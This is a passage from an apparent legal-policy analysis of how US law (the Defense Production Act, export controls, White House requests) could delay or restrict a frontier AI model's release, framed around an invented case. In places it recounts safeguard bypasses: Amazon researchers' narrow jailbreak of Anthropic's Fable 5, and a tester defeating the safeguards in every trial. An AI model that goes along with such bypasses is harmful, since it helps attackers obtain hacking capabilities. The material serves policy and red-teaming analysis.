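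### The revocation, and how to revive the power

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, so Commerce no longer had a presidential instruction to collect the reports. Three days later he ordered agencies to review what they had done under the Biden order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. BIS had not finalised its proposed rule, so companies never had to follow the quarterly schedule.

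Trump withdrew Biden's instruction to use the power in Section 705, but the power itself survived because Congress had enacted it and only Congress can repeal it.

To use the Act again, a President would need it to be in force or would have to rely on the doubtful two-year clause. A new executive order would be useful as a public statement of purpose, but Commerce may not need one because it already holds the delegated power. The June 2026 order is not an obstacle, because its voluntary scheme disclaims mandatory licensing, which is different from a demand for information.

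The government must next choose between a single demand and a standing rule. For one developer and one model, BIS could define the inquiry, check what CAISI already has and send a subpoena within days. In version A, that might be just fast enough if the developer cooperates. If it refuses, the government has to go to court, and the release date could easily pass before a judge rules.

A standing rule for the whole industry would take longer. Regulations under the DPA are exempt from the ordinary federal rulemaking procedure, but the Act itself requires at least 30 days for public comment. Officials can waive this for a temporary rule in urgent and compelling circumstances. A future rule should require developers to report serious test results within a day or two, whoever ran the test. This would cover results from foreign testers and remove most of the reporting delay in the 2024 proposal.

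### Whether section 705 supports standing safety reports

Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbying groups questioned the Biden order's use of the DPA. In a memorandum written before the proposed rule, the Institute for Law & AI said it knew of no lawsuit over the issue. The order's revocation then removed the reason to sue, so the dispute remains unresolved.

Critics argued that the Act is about production, not restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. The institute seems right to call both arguments legally dubious. A reporting duty doesn't restrict what a company may build or sell, and section 705 doesn't require the President to declare an emergency.

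The objection from past practice is stronger. BIS has mostly used section 705 for one-time surveys of an industry's condition. In November 2026, for example, BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on what is holding back 3D printing for defence, according to Newsroom America, which files the story under the DPA. The Biden order, by contrast, called for reports in peacetime on an "ongoing basis", with no end date. When Congress reauthorised the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush said that collecting industrial data in peacetime would intrude inappropriately on American businesses. His remark has no legal force, but a company challenging a new reporting rule would surely quote it.

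Defenders can point to the text of section 705, which allows the President to act "by regulation" and to require reports and "the keeping of such records". All of these fit a continuing duty at least as well as a single questionnaire. In 2003 Congress added that the power "includes" studies of the industrial base, which suggests that such studies are one use among several.

The government would find it harder to show that the information is "necessary or appropriate" to enforce or administer the DPA itself, as the Act requires. BIS therefore presented its proposal as a way to learn whether American industry could supply safe and reliable models for national defence. That argument is reasonable for models that the military or its suppliers use. It is weaker for a chatbot that worries officials because criminals might misuse it, and weaker still if BIS wants the answers to support an order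 under export control law. The part of the definition that covers critical infrastructure helps the government's case, but officials would still have to connect each question to a programme under the Act.

If AISI had seen a model break into a simulated company network, a single, specific demand for information about that model would probably survive a legal challenge. A permanent requirement to file safety reports would be less certain to survive, but its chances would improve if BIS tied the questions to defence supply and limited how long the duty lasted.

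### Why a report never held up a release

The Biden order required companies to report their test results, but not to wait for a reply before releasing a model. A developer could have reported that its model helped novices make biological weapons and released the model the same day without breaching the order.

Section 706 of the DPA allows the government to ask a court for an injunction against anyone who is violating the Act or is about to. A court could use it to make a silent developer answer, but not to stop the developer from releasing a dangerous model, because the release would not violate the Act.

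A rule might give the government slightly more control over a release by requiring a full report some days beforehand. A developer that skipped the report would break the rule, and a court might delay the release until it complied. But the developer could end the delay by filing an honest report, however alarming the findings. If BIS kept asking questions to postpone the launch, the reporting rule would start to work as a licensing system, and the developer would argue that Congress never authorised one.

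### Whether Title I could hold a model back

Title I authorizes orders that a company must obey, so it is more likely to give the government a way to restrain a developer. The priorities power lets the government attach a "DO" or "DX" rating to a contract. Rated contracts take precedence over unrated ones, and DX contracts take precedence over DO contracts. The allocations power lets the President direct how materials, services and facilities are used.

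The Institute for Law & AI describes two ways a President might try this. The government could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that meet its safety requirements, or it could order a company that doesn't meet them to put other work ahead of its dangerous model. The institute calls such a use of the Act unprecedentedly aggressive and thinks it unlikely.

The second idea would do little in version A. Suppose the Pentagon gave the developer a DX-rated contract to help secure military networks. The developer would have to do that work first. But training, the expensive part, is already over, and the developer could still legally release its model if it had engineers and computing power to spare.

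The allocation power looks stronger as written. Under BIS's regulations, a type of allocation order called a directive can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or prohibit the use of selected facilities. A government lawyer could argue that this covers an order to stop running the model in the developer's data centres. In version B, such an order would cut off every user, American or foreign.

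The rest of the law weighs against using these powers to limit who gets a finished AI model. Title I bars the President from controlling the general distribution of a material in the marketplace unless the President finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to the civilian market. BIS's regulations likewise reserve allocation for cases where the priorities power cannot secure enough supply or would cause severe disruption. AI chips might meet these tests in a crisis, but a finished model would not, because the developer can copy it at almost no cost and the government's objection is that too many people will have it.

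The government could claim that it needs the chips for defence and take the data centre capacity on which the model runs. If it did need them, the order might be lawful, and shutting down the model would be a side effect. If officials had no use for the chips and only wanted to stop the model, the developer could use the officials' emails about AISI's report to show this.

Past practice helps the government only a little. In April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocations power to reserve scarce masks and gloves for domestic use and barred companies from exporting them without its approval. That rule blocked sales to some buyers, but its aim was to secure supplies for Americans. Officials also used priority ratings to get more masks, ventilators and vaccine supplies. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic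 supply its models for military uses the company had refused, which is also a demand for more supply. An order to withhold a product because it is dangerous would be new, and in version C it would not affect the copies that strangers already have.

The Act offers some help if developers accept a delay. Section 708 lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence with the President's approval, and gives them a defence against antitrust suits over what they do to carry out those agreements. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that developers could use this to share information about dangerous capabilities or agree to pause large training runs. Section 708 is exempt from the December expiry. But no company has to join, and ten days is very little time for the Attorney General, who must first find that the purpose could not be achieved by an agreement that restricts competition less.

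## Asking a developer to delay or fix a model

An official can ask a developer to hold back a model or repair its safeguards without citing any statute, and the Trump administration has relied heavily on such requests since June 2026. One request led OpenAI to delay the public launch of GPT-5.6 by 13 days. A developer that refuses breaks no law, though officials may then look for a legal power to compel it. A request can become unlawful if officials back it with threats, but the leading cases on such threats protect speech and may offer little protection to a developer whose model is good at hacking.

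### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

Section 3 of the order gave agencies 60 days from 2 June 2026 to create a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for early access. The director of the NSA sets a threshold on the benchmark after consulting other officials, and a model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model". Under the text in the Federal Register, developers can use the framework to:

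- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners"
- choose, together with the government, which trusted partners get the model early

The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a finding that a model helps novices make a biological weapon would not bring that model under the order. AISI's finding in the invented case is relevant because it is about hacking.

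The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, though people often describe the period as a review before public release. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners' head start can last. Just Security pointed out that a developer and the government could, in theory, agree to keep a model among the trusted partners indefinitely. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days of access instead of 30, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

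The order has no procedure for a bad result. If the NSA found on day 20 that a model could break into banks' computer systems, the order would not require the developer to delay or fix it.

Section 3(c), the disclaimer about mandatory licensing, stops officials from reading section 3 as a source of licensing power. It doesn't stop them from using powers they already have, which section 5(a) expressly preserves. BIS used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days after the President signed the order. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue under the order if officials treated the voluntary scheme as compulsory.

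### The unpublished framework

Agencies finished the framework in early August, and White House staff reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on 4 August. The White House decided to show the details only to participating companies, which left American allies unsure of its contents too, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters a good deal to a British tester, because the White House had asked in September that models not be shared with AISI.

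Most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risk". Officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. Several agencies share the review, during which the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail. Even the developer's staff may have only limited use of the model during this time.

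Testing a launch-ready model best shows officials what customers will get, because developers usually add filters and other safeguards late in development. But testing this late leaves little time to fix a serious problem before the planned launch. The framework also seems to leave out models with published weights, which would exclude version C of the invented case, where a delay before release would have helped most.

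### OpenAI and GPT-5.6

In late June, two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, asked OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 only to a few partners that the government had approved. OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had not previously asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

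OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 24 June. Axios' source said Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it, but the sources in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* described a call in which Lutnick warned Altman not to release the model publicly without prior approval.

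On 26 June OpenAI gave around 20 companies access to GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) write that OpenAI sent names to the government, which gave feedback.

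OpenAI said in its launch announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, that it was limiting access at the government's request. It said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks. By OpenAI's account, the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, had not reached the "Cyber Critical" threshold in the company's safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

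CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, and OpenAI made the model public on 9 July. A White House official denied any such approval, saying in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

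The official was right about the law, but OpenAI's launch had waited for a green light, which the company said it received. Altman later said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He didn't say what they were, so nobody outside the talks can tell whether the 13 days made GPT-5.6 safer.

### The September accord and its deadlines

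On 29 September President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Reports from December list Musk's company as SpaceX.) According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, frontier developers should have:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use
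- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Mascellino adds that the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but the accord creates no regulatory requirements. None of the published coverage describes a promise to delay a model when a government tester finds it dangerous. If AISI's result reached an auditor or a board committee, they could press the company to act on it, but they would answer to the company rather than the US government.

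The President announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it and that its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) writes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that one of the vice chairs, defence undersecretary Emil Michael, will build a system for developers to give early warning of hacks, jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and other problems. The task force would probably want to hear that AISI got past the safeguards in the invented case. Its leaders told companies that "delayed notification"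 and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated. But the task force can't create a penalty just by warning companies, and its first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed dates for the accord's promises. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Date | What each company has said it will do |
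|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own staff team to keep watch on the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put basic in-house standards for the controls into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check its compliance |

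A company that misses one of these dates faces no penalty under the accord (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). It might get bad press and an angry call from the White House. If it falsely told customers or investors that it had hired an auditor, it could get into trouble under consumer protection or securities law, but only for the false statement. The companies have also set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could hire one on 31 December and release a new model the next morning without missing a deadline.

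### Cooperation, or licensing without a law

Supporters of the voluntary approach can point to how fast it worked. Within about two weeks of asking, the government got a restricted launch, more testing and changes to the model, without issuing a new rule or going to court. Under the reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024, officials could have waited four months just for answers to their questions.

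Developers also have their own reasons to take part. CSIS notes that the June order mainly extended the large developers' existing testing agreements with CAISI to more agencies. Government testers may alert a company to a flaw before criminals find it, and a government review reassures customers. Just Security, which is much more critical of the arrangement, adds that the leading companies get a say in rules that will also affect their smaller competitors. A voluntary scheme is also easier to change than a statute, which is useful when models improve every few months, and it lets a developer refuse a foolish request and release the model.

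Critics doubt that a developer can really refuse. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the system "voluntary" in name only, given what BIS did to Anthropic. It argues that three steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone: officials set the standard a model must meet, choose who gets it early and decide when the public can have it.

A commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute reaches almost the same conclusion, and also calls the arrangement worse in some respects than formal licensing. Cato dislikes how the FDA approves medicines, but the FDA must decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, under powers Congress spelled out, and a company can contest the result. The developers of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 had no public standard to meet and no way to appeal. According to Cato, the government justified the action against Anthropic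 with verbal evidence and no report from an expert evaluation.

Secrecy also makes abuse easier. The Center for American Progress imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee, but not its Democratic counterpart, as a trusted partner before an election. Nothing in the published order would prevent this. But neither the Center nor Cato objects to every restriction. The Center accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review. Cato also wants Congress to set the terms, which bills such as the MONITOR Act might do.

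The critics describe the events of June better than the White House official did. "Voluntary" is a poor description of a company submitting its customers' names to the government and waiting for approval. But "licensing" overstates the government's power in one respect. Selling a medicine without approval is illegal everywhere in the United States. The export control power behind the June requests covers foreign access, so a developer that could verify its users' nationality might refuse a request, lose its foreign customers and still serve Americans. Few companies would want to make such an expensive choice, but a true licensing law would not allow it.

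### When a request becomes coercion

Officials may criticise a company and try to persuade it, but the First Amendment forbids them to use threats to make a private party suppress speech. The Supreme Court established this in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent a distributor lists of books and magazines that it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission had no power to ban a book or prosecute anyone, but its notices mentioned that it could recommend prosecutions and that the police had the lists. Police officers visited the distributor to ask what it had done in response, and it stopped selling the titles. The Court held 8–1 that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though the distributor was technically free to ignore the notices. It also allowed officials to talk informally with companies if the purpose is genuinely to help them comply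 with a valid law.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court applied the principle to an official with regulatory power. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had told the insurer Lloyd's that she would go easier on unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously allowed the lawsuit to proceed. They held that an official violates the First Amendment if her conduct, in context, "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat" of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Lower courts consider the official's words and tone, whether she has regulatory power over the listener, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether she mentioned bad consequences.

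The evidence on these points is mixed for the GPT-5.6 request. Lutnick clearly had power over OpenAI, because BIS is part of his department and had acted against Anthropic only 12 days before the call. Accounts of his tone conflict, and a court would want to know exactly what he said. OpenAI disliked the request but publicly described its own decision as a step towards wider release, and no press account mentions a stated penalty.

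Even a clear threat might not be enough, because the developer would also have to show that the government was trying to suppress speech. Officials who want to delay a model that breaks into networks are worried about its abilities rather than an opinion. The developer would reply that releasing software is a form of publication. In cases about encryption and DVD-copying software, federal appeals courts have accepted that computer code can be speech, but they have also let the government regulate what code does when someone runs it. A request to delay a hacking tool looks much closer to that kind of regulation.

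The answer would be different if officials asked for changes to what a model says about politics. The Center for American Progress fears that the administration could secretly demand such changes as a condition of release. Such a demand, backed by a hint about export controls, would closely resemble *Vullo*.

Without a speech claim, a developer has fewer arguments. It could argue that officials exceeded their powers, as President Truman did when he seized the steel mills, but Truman had issued an order, and the government would answer that it only made a request. Courts also usually review only an agency's final decisions, and a phone call rarely counts as a final decision. The developer would be unlikely to win damages. A federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that Vullo was immune from the NRA's damages claim because the law had not been clear enough when she acted, and the Supreme Court held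 in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) that people can't sue federal officers personally for damages over First Amendment retaliation. The developer could still ask a judge to order the officials to stop, but it would often be quicker to ignore the request and launch the model.

### The ten days in version A

In version A, AISI's report arrives ten days before the planned release. No single office handles requests to developers. Two White House offices, the Commerce Secretary and CAISI all took part in the GPT-5.6 episode, and the Super Intelligence Force has been set up since. An official at CAISI should therefore speak to the Office of the National Cyber Director first, so that the developer doesn't get two different requests on the same day. The official should also ask the NSA whether the model meets its threshold for a "covered" designation. The designation has no binding effect, but it would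 bring the model within the framework and make the request look less improvised.

CAISI can then call the developer's safety team, assuming that the company has a testing agreement. Ten days is too short for the full 30-day review, so a narrow request has the best chance. The official could ask the developer to:

- provide the launch-ready version and a list of every safeguard it has changed since AISI's tests
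- let CAISI, and AISI if possible, try again to get past the safeguards
- limit the launch to vetted customers, such as companies that defend networks, until the safeguards hold
- watch for attacks after launch and report them quickly

The developer will want to know what counts as passing, which OpenAI and Anthropic never learned from any public standard. AISI got past the safeguards in every trial, so a few failed attempts would be encouraging but not conclusive. If testers try 10 times and fail every time, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After 60 failures in a row, the upper limit falls to about 5%. These limits assume that the attempts are independent and resemble what real attackers would do, and clever attackers will try things the testers didn't. The calculation still gives both sides a target they can reach within a week if testing is automated.

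A developer that refuses has broken no law, and neither the June order nor the accord provides a penalty. The official can warn the company that BIS is considering a licence requirement for foreign access, if that is true and the facts support it. The official should not mention the company's defence contracts, its tax affairs or an unrelated investigation, because such a threat would have nothing to do with the danger and the developer's lawyers would cite it in any lawsuit. The official would be wise to have a second person on the call and keep a written record.

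Officials could still demand information under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, or warn potential customers publicly if secrecy rules allow, but neither step would stop the launch. To restrict the model against the developer's will, the government has to act through the Bureau of Industry and Security, which can act within hours but only under export control law.

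## Ordering access cut off under export control law

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a company to get an export licence by sending it an "is-informed" letter, and a company that then wilfully exports without the licence commits a crime. This power works within hours, as it did with Anthropic on 12 June 2026. But it probably doesn't cover customers who only use a model over the internet, and it gives officials no authority over American users.

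### From launch to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards meant to block hacking and other dangerous uses, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and none found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities at once.

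Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could use one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power. An official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release after learning of the result.

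Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, quotes its main requirement, that Anthropic apply for a licence before any export of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties, which for a wilful violation can reach a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't tell foreign customers from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone that night but kept its other models online.

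On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions, as Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters. Anthropic's technical staff went to the Commerce Department the next day, and talks continued for two weeks.

Lutnick eased the restrictions on 26 June. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under the original order. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

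On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists the three commitments in his withdrawal letter: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter set no criteria for that decision and gave the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

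### Two accounts of the danger

The government treated the bypass as a serious threat. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated it, that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, presents both Sacks's account and the company's. The official who spoke to Axios added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own defences, which might happen within weeks.

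Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. When committee members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for assessment.

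Anthropic thought the government had misunderstood a minor finding. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence by the evening of 12 June. The company reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. The technique it described amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It found simple flaws that were already known. In later tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every other model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration code. The company still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. It says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

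A person close to the company told Freifeld that the government had also tested Fable 5 before launch and approved its release. This doesn't necessarily contradict Sacks, since officials could have approved the model and changed their minds when they saw Amazon's result.

The main disagreement is over whether the technique gave attackers anything they couldn't already get from other models. The public evidence favours Anthropic, but Anthropic produced nearly all of it. The government has not published a technical report, and it may have had classified information that would support a different conclusion. Some observers suspected the government had another motive, because the Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year.

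Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute, but that this order did not meet that standard.

The June case is a useful guide to what might happen after a British warning, because the evidence came from an outside tester in both. AISI has some advantages over Amazon as a source. It is a government body with no investment in the developer, and in the invented case it got past the safeguards in every trial and watched the model break into a whole simulated network. Even so, an official should ask CAISI to run the same test on models already on sale. If several of them perform as well, the developer will make Anthropic's argument, and BIS will have trouble explaining why only one company needs a licence.

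### The two provisions behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian products with military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The regulations apply to nearly all goods, software and technology in the United States, though most items need no licence for most destinations.

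Commerce has fairly often sent is-informed letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letters are private, and a public rule often follows. The method was familiar, but Commerce had never used it to restrict every foreign person in the world. Letters are quick partly because they need few approvals. Kessler told Congress that BIS doesn't need the State, Defense and Energy departments to sign off on a letter, although those departments do review licence applications.

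Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on two provisions. One is section 4817 of title 50 of the US Code, part of ECRA, which deals with emerging technologies essential to national security. It expressly allows interim controls, including "informing a person that a license is required". But the text on govinfo limits those controls to technologies that several agencies have identified through a regular process that includes a public comment period.

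On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the required process before controlling the two models, and on what authority it could skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*, 2026). The government could answer that "interim" controls are meant for the period before the process finishes. That would make practical sense, but it fits the text badly, because the statute applies interim controls to technology that the agencies have already identified. Kessler's statement that the letter had no interagency review also weakens this answer.

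Section 744.22(b) of the EAR gives the government a stronger legal basis because it applies to any item subject to the regulations, even if no one has identified it as an emerging technology. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* requires BIS to first find an "unacceptable risk" that the item will be used for military intelligence purposes in certain countries, or reach their military intelligence services. The countries include China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela, Cuba, Iran and North Korea.

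A test result alone does not meet this condition. AISI's report in the invented case would establish that the model can hack and that its safeguards fail, but not who is likely to misuse it. American intelligence agencies would have to supply evidence of that, for example by showing that a Russian military unit already uses American models in its attacks. Mayer Brown thinks the finding against Anthropic had a factual basis, given what the public already knew about the models' hacking ability.

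The worldwide scope is harder to defend. Lutnick cited a rule about a short list of hostile countries to restrict everyone from Canadian hospitals to Japanese students. The government's best reply is that section 744.22 covers Chinese or Russian military intelligence services "wherever located", and that one of their officers could open an account from London under a false name. That is a real problem with online services, but it seems a better argument for making the developer check who its customers are than for cutting off all foreigners.

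### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Even if BIS can prove the risk, it can require a licence only for an export or a related transfer. BIS's *Export* defines an export to include "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". The definition also covers releasing technology or source code, "but not object code", to a foreign person inside the country. Source code is what programmers write, and object code is the version a computer runs.

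A release to a foreign person in the United States is called a deemed export, and the regulations treat it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. An act counts as a release only if it reveals something, and SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from an American national laboratory, gives examples such as letting someone read controlled plans or discussing controlled technology with them.

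These definitions give different answers for different ways of sharing a model:

| What happens | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
| The developer sends the weights to a data centre abroad | Yes, on a plain reading |
| A foreign employee in the United States gets access to the weights | Probably, as a deemed export |
| A foreign customer sends prompts to a model on American servers | Disputed, and probably not |
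| The model's answer contains controlled technical information | Arguably, but only of that information |
| Someone abroad downloads weights that are already public | Generally outside the regulations |

Most of the dispute in June was about the third row. The sentence Bloomberg quoted from Lutnick's letter mentions exporting the models but not using them over the internet. Anthropic and most of the lawyers who wrote about the letter still read it as a ban on foreign access. Anthropic was facing criminal penalties on a Friday evening and had little reason to test a narrower reading.

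Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that ordinary use is not a release, because a customer who sends a prompt gets an answer but never sees the weights, the source code or the model's design. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that merely having potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS had published advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies rely heavily on these opinions and that BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

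One of the government's several possible responses concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of copying its models' abilities this way. The government could argue that if enough replies can reproduce much of a model, giving access to them is a slow way of exporting the model.

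The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to recovering source code from object code. A skilled programmer can sometimes do this, but BIS still doesn't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is less useful for customers abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export. But a customer who uses a hosted model abroad doesn't receive the model, so the government still has to explain what was exported. Distillation also requires many queries, so a German accountant who asks 20 questions about a spreadsheet isn't copying the model. The distillation argument might justify limits on bulk use by foreign AI companies, but it has no connection to AISI's finding about safeguards.

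Rozenshtein considers a more promising argument, that the model's outputs may be controlled technology. The EAR define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. An answer containing such information leaves the developer's servers and reaches the customer, so the information has clearly been released. The regulations already control some technology for developing "intrusion software", with exceptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. Detailed instructions for building a new hacking tool could therefore need a licence, whether a person or a model wrote them.

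This theory doesn't easily support a ban on the whole model. Almost all answers contain nothing that export law controls, and Lutnick's letter named the models rather than any kind of output. To block all foreign use, the government would have to argue that the developer can't reliably block the dangerous answers, so it must block all answers. Whether that argument holds depends on how well the safeguards work, as Rozenshtein points out, and in June the two sides disagreed about this. If AISI had got past the safeguards in every trial, the government's position would be much stronger.

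BIS would do better to base its next letter on the model's outputs. It could require a licence for answers that give foreign users defined kinds of attack information, and let the developer choose how to comply, such as by fixing its filters, checking its customers or switching the model off. This would be easier to connect to existing export rules, though hard to enforce. Just Security has pointed out that officials designed these rules for single transfers of fixed information between known parties, while a chatbot writes new answers on demand for users who may not be identifiable.

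Another provision restricts helping someone obtain technology through "access information", BIS's term for things like passwords and decryption keys. This provision also requires an underlying release of technology or software. A login to a hosted model lets the customer use the model but not inspect its weights, so the provision adds little to the government's power to cut off access.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to items under the EAR. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take it as a sign that BIS lacks this power today, since there would otherwise be little need for the bill.

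That inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Congress sometimes passes a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has, and courts are wary of using a later bill to interpret an earlier statute. BIS's own opinions are better evidence, because they show how the agency read its rules before it had a reason to read them differently. If the bill became law, it would remove much of the doubt about BIS's power over foreign customers, but it would not extend that power to Americans.

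The export lawyer Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives the best practical case for the government. Export controls have always covered software and other intangible goods, and if foreigners may be about to gain dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical details later. That may be sensible policy, but under the regulations as they stood in June, the critics have the better legal argument about ordinary hosted use. Anthropic complied and negotiated rather than take the question to court, but one of its customers filed a lawsuit that raises it.

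### Why the law fits safety badly

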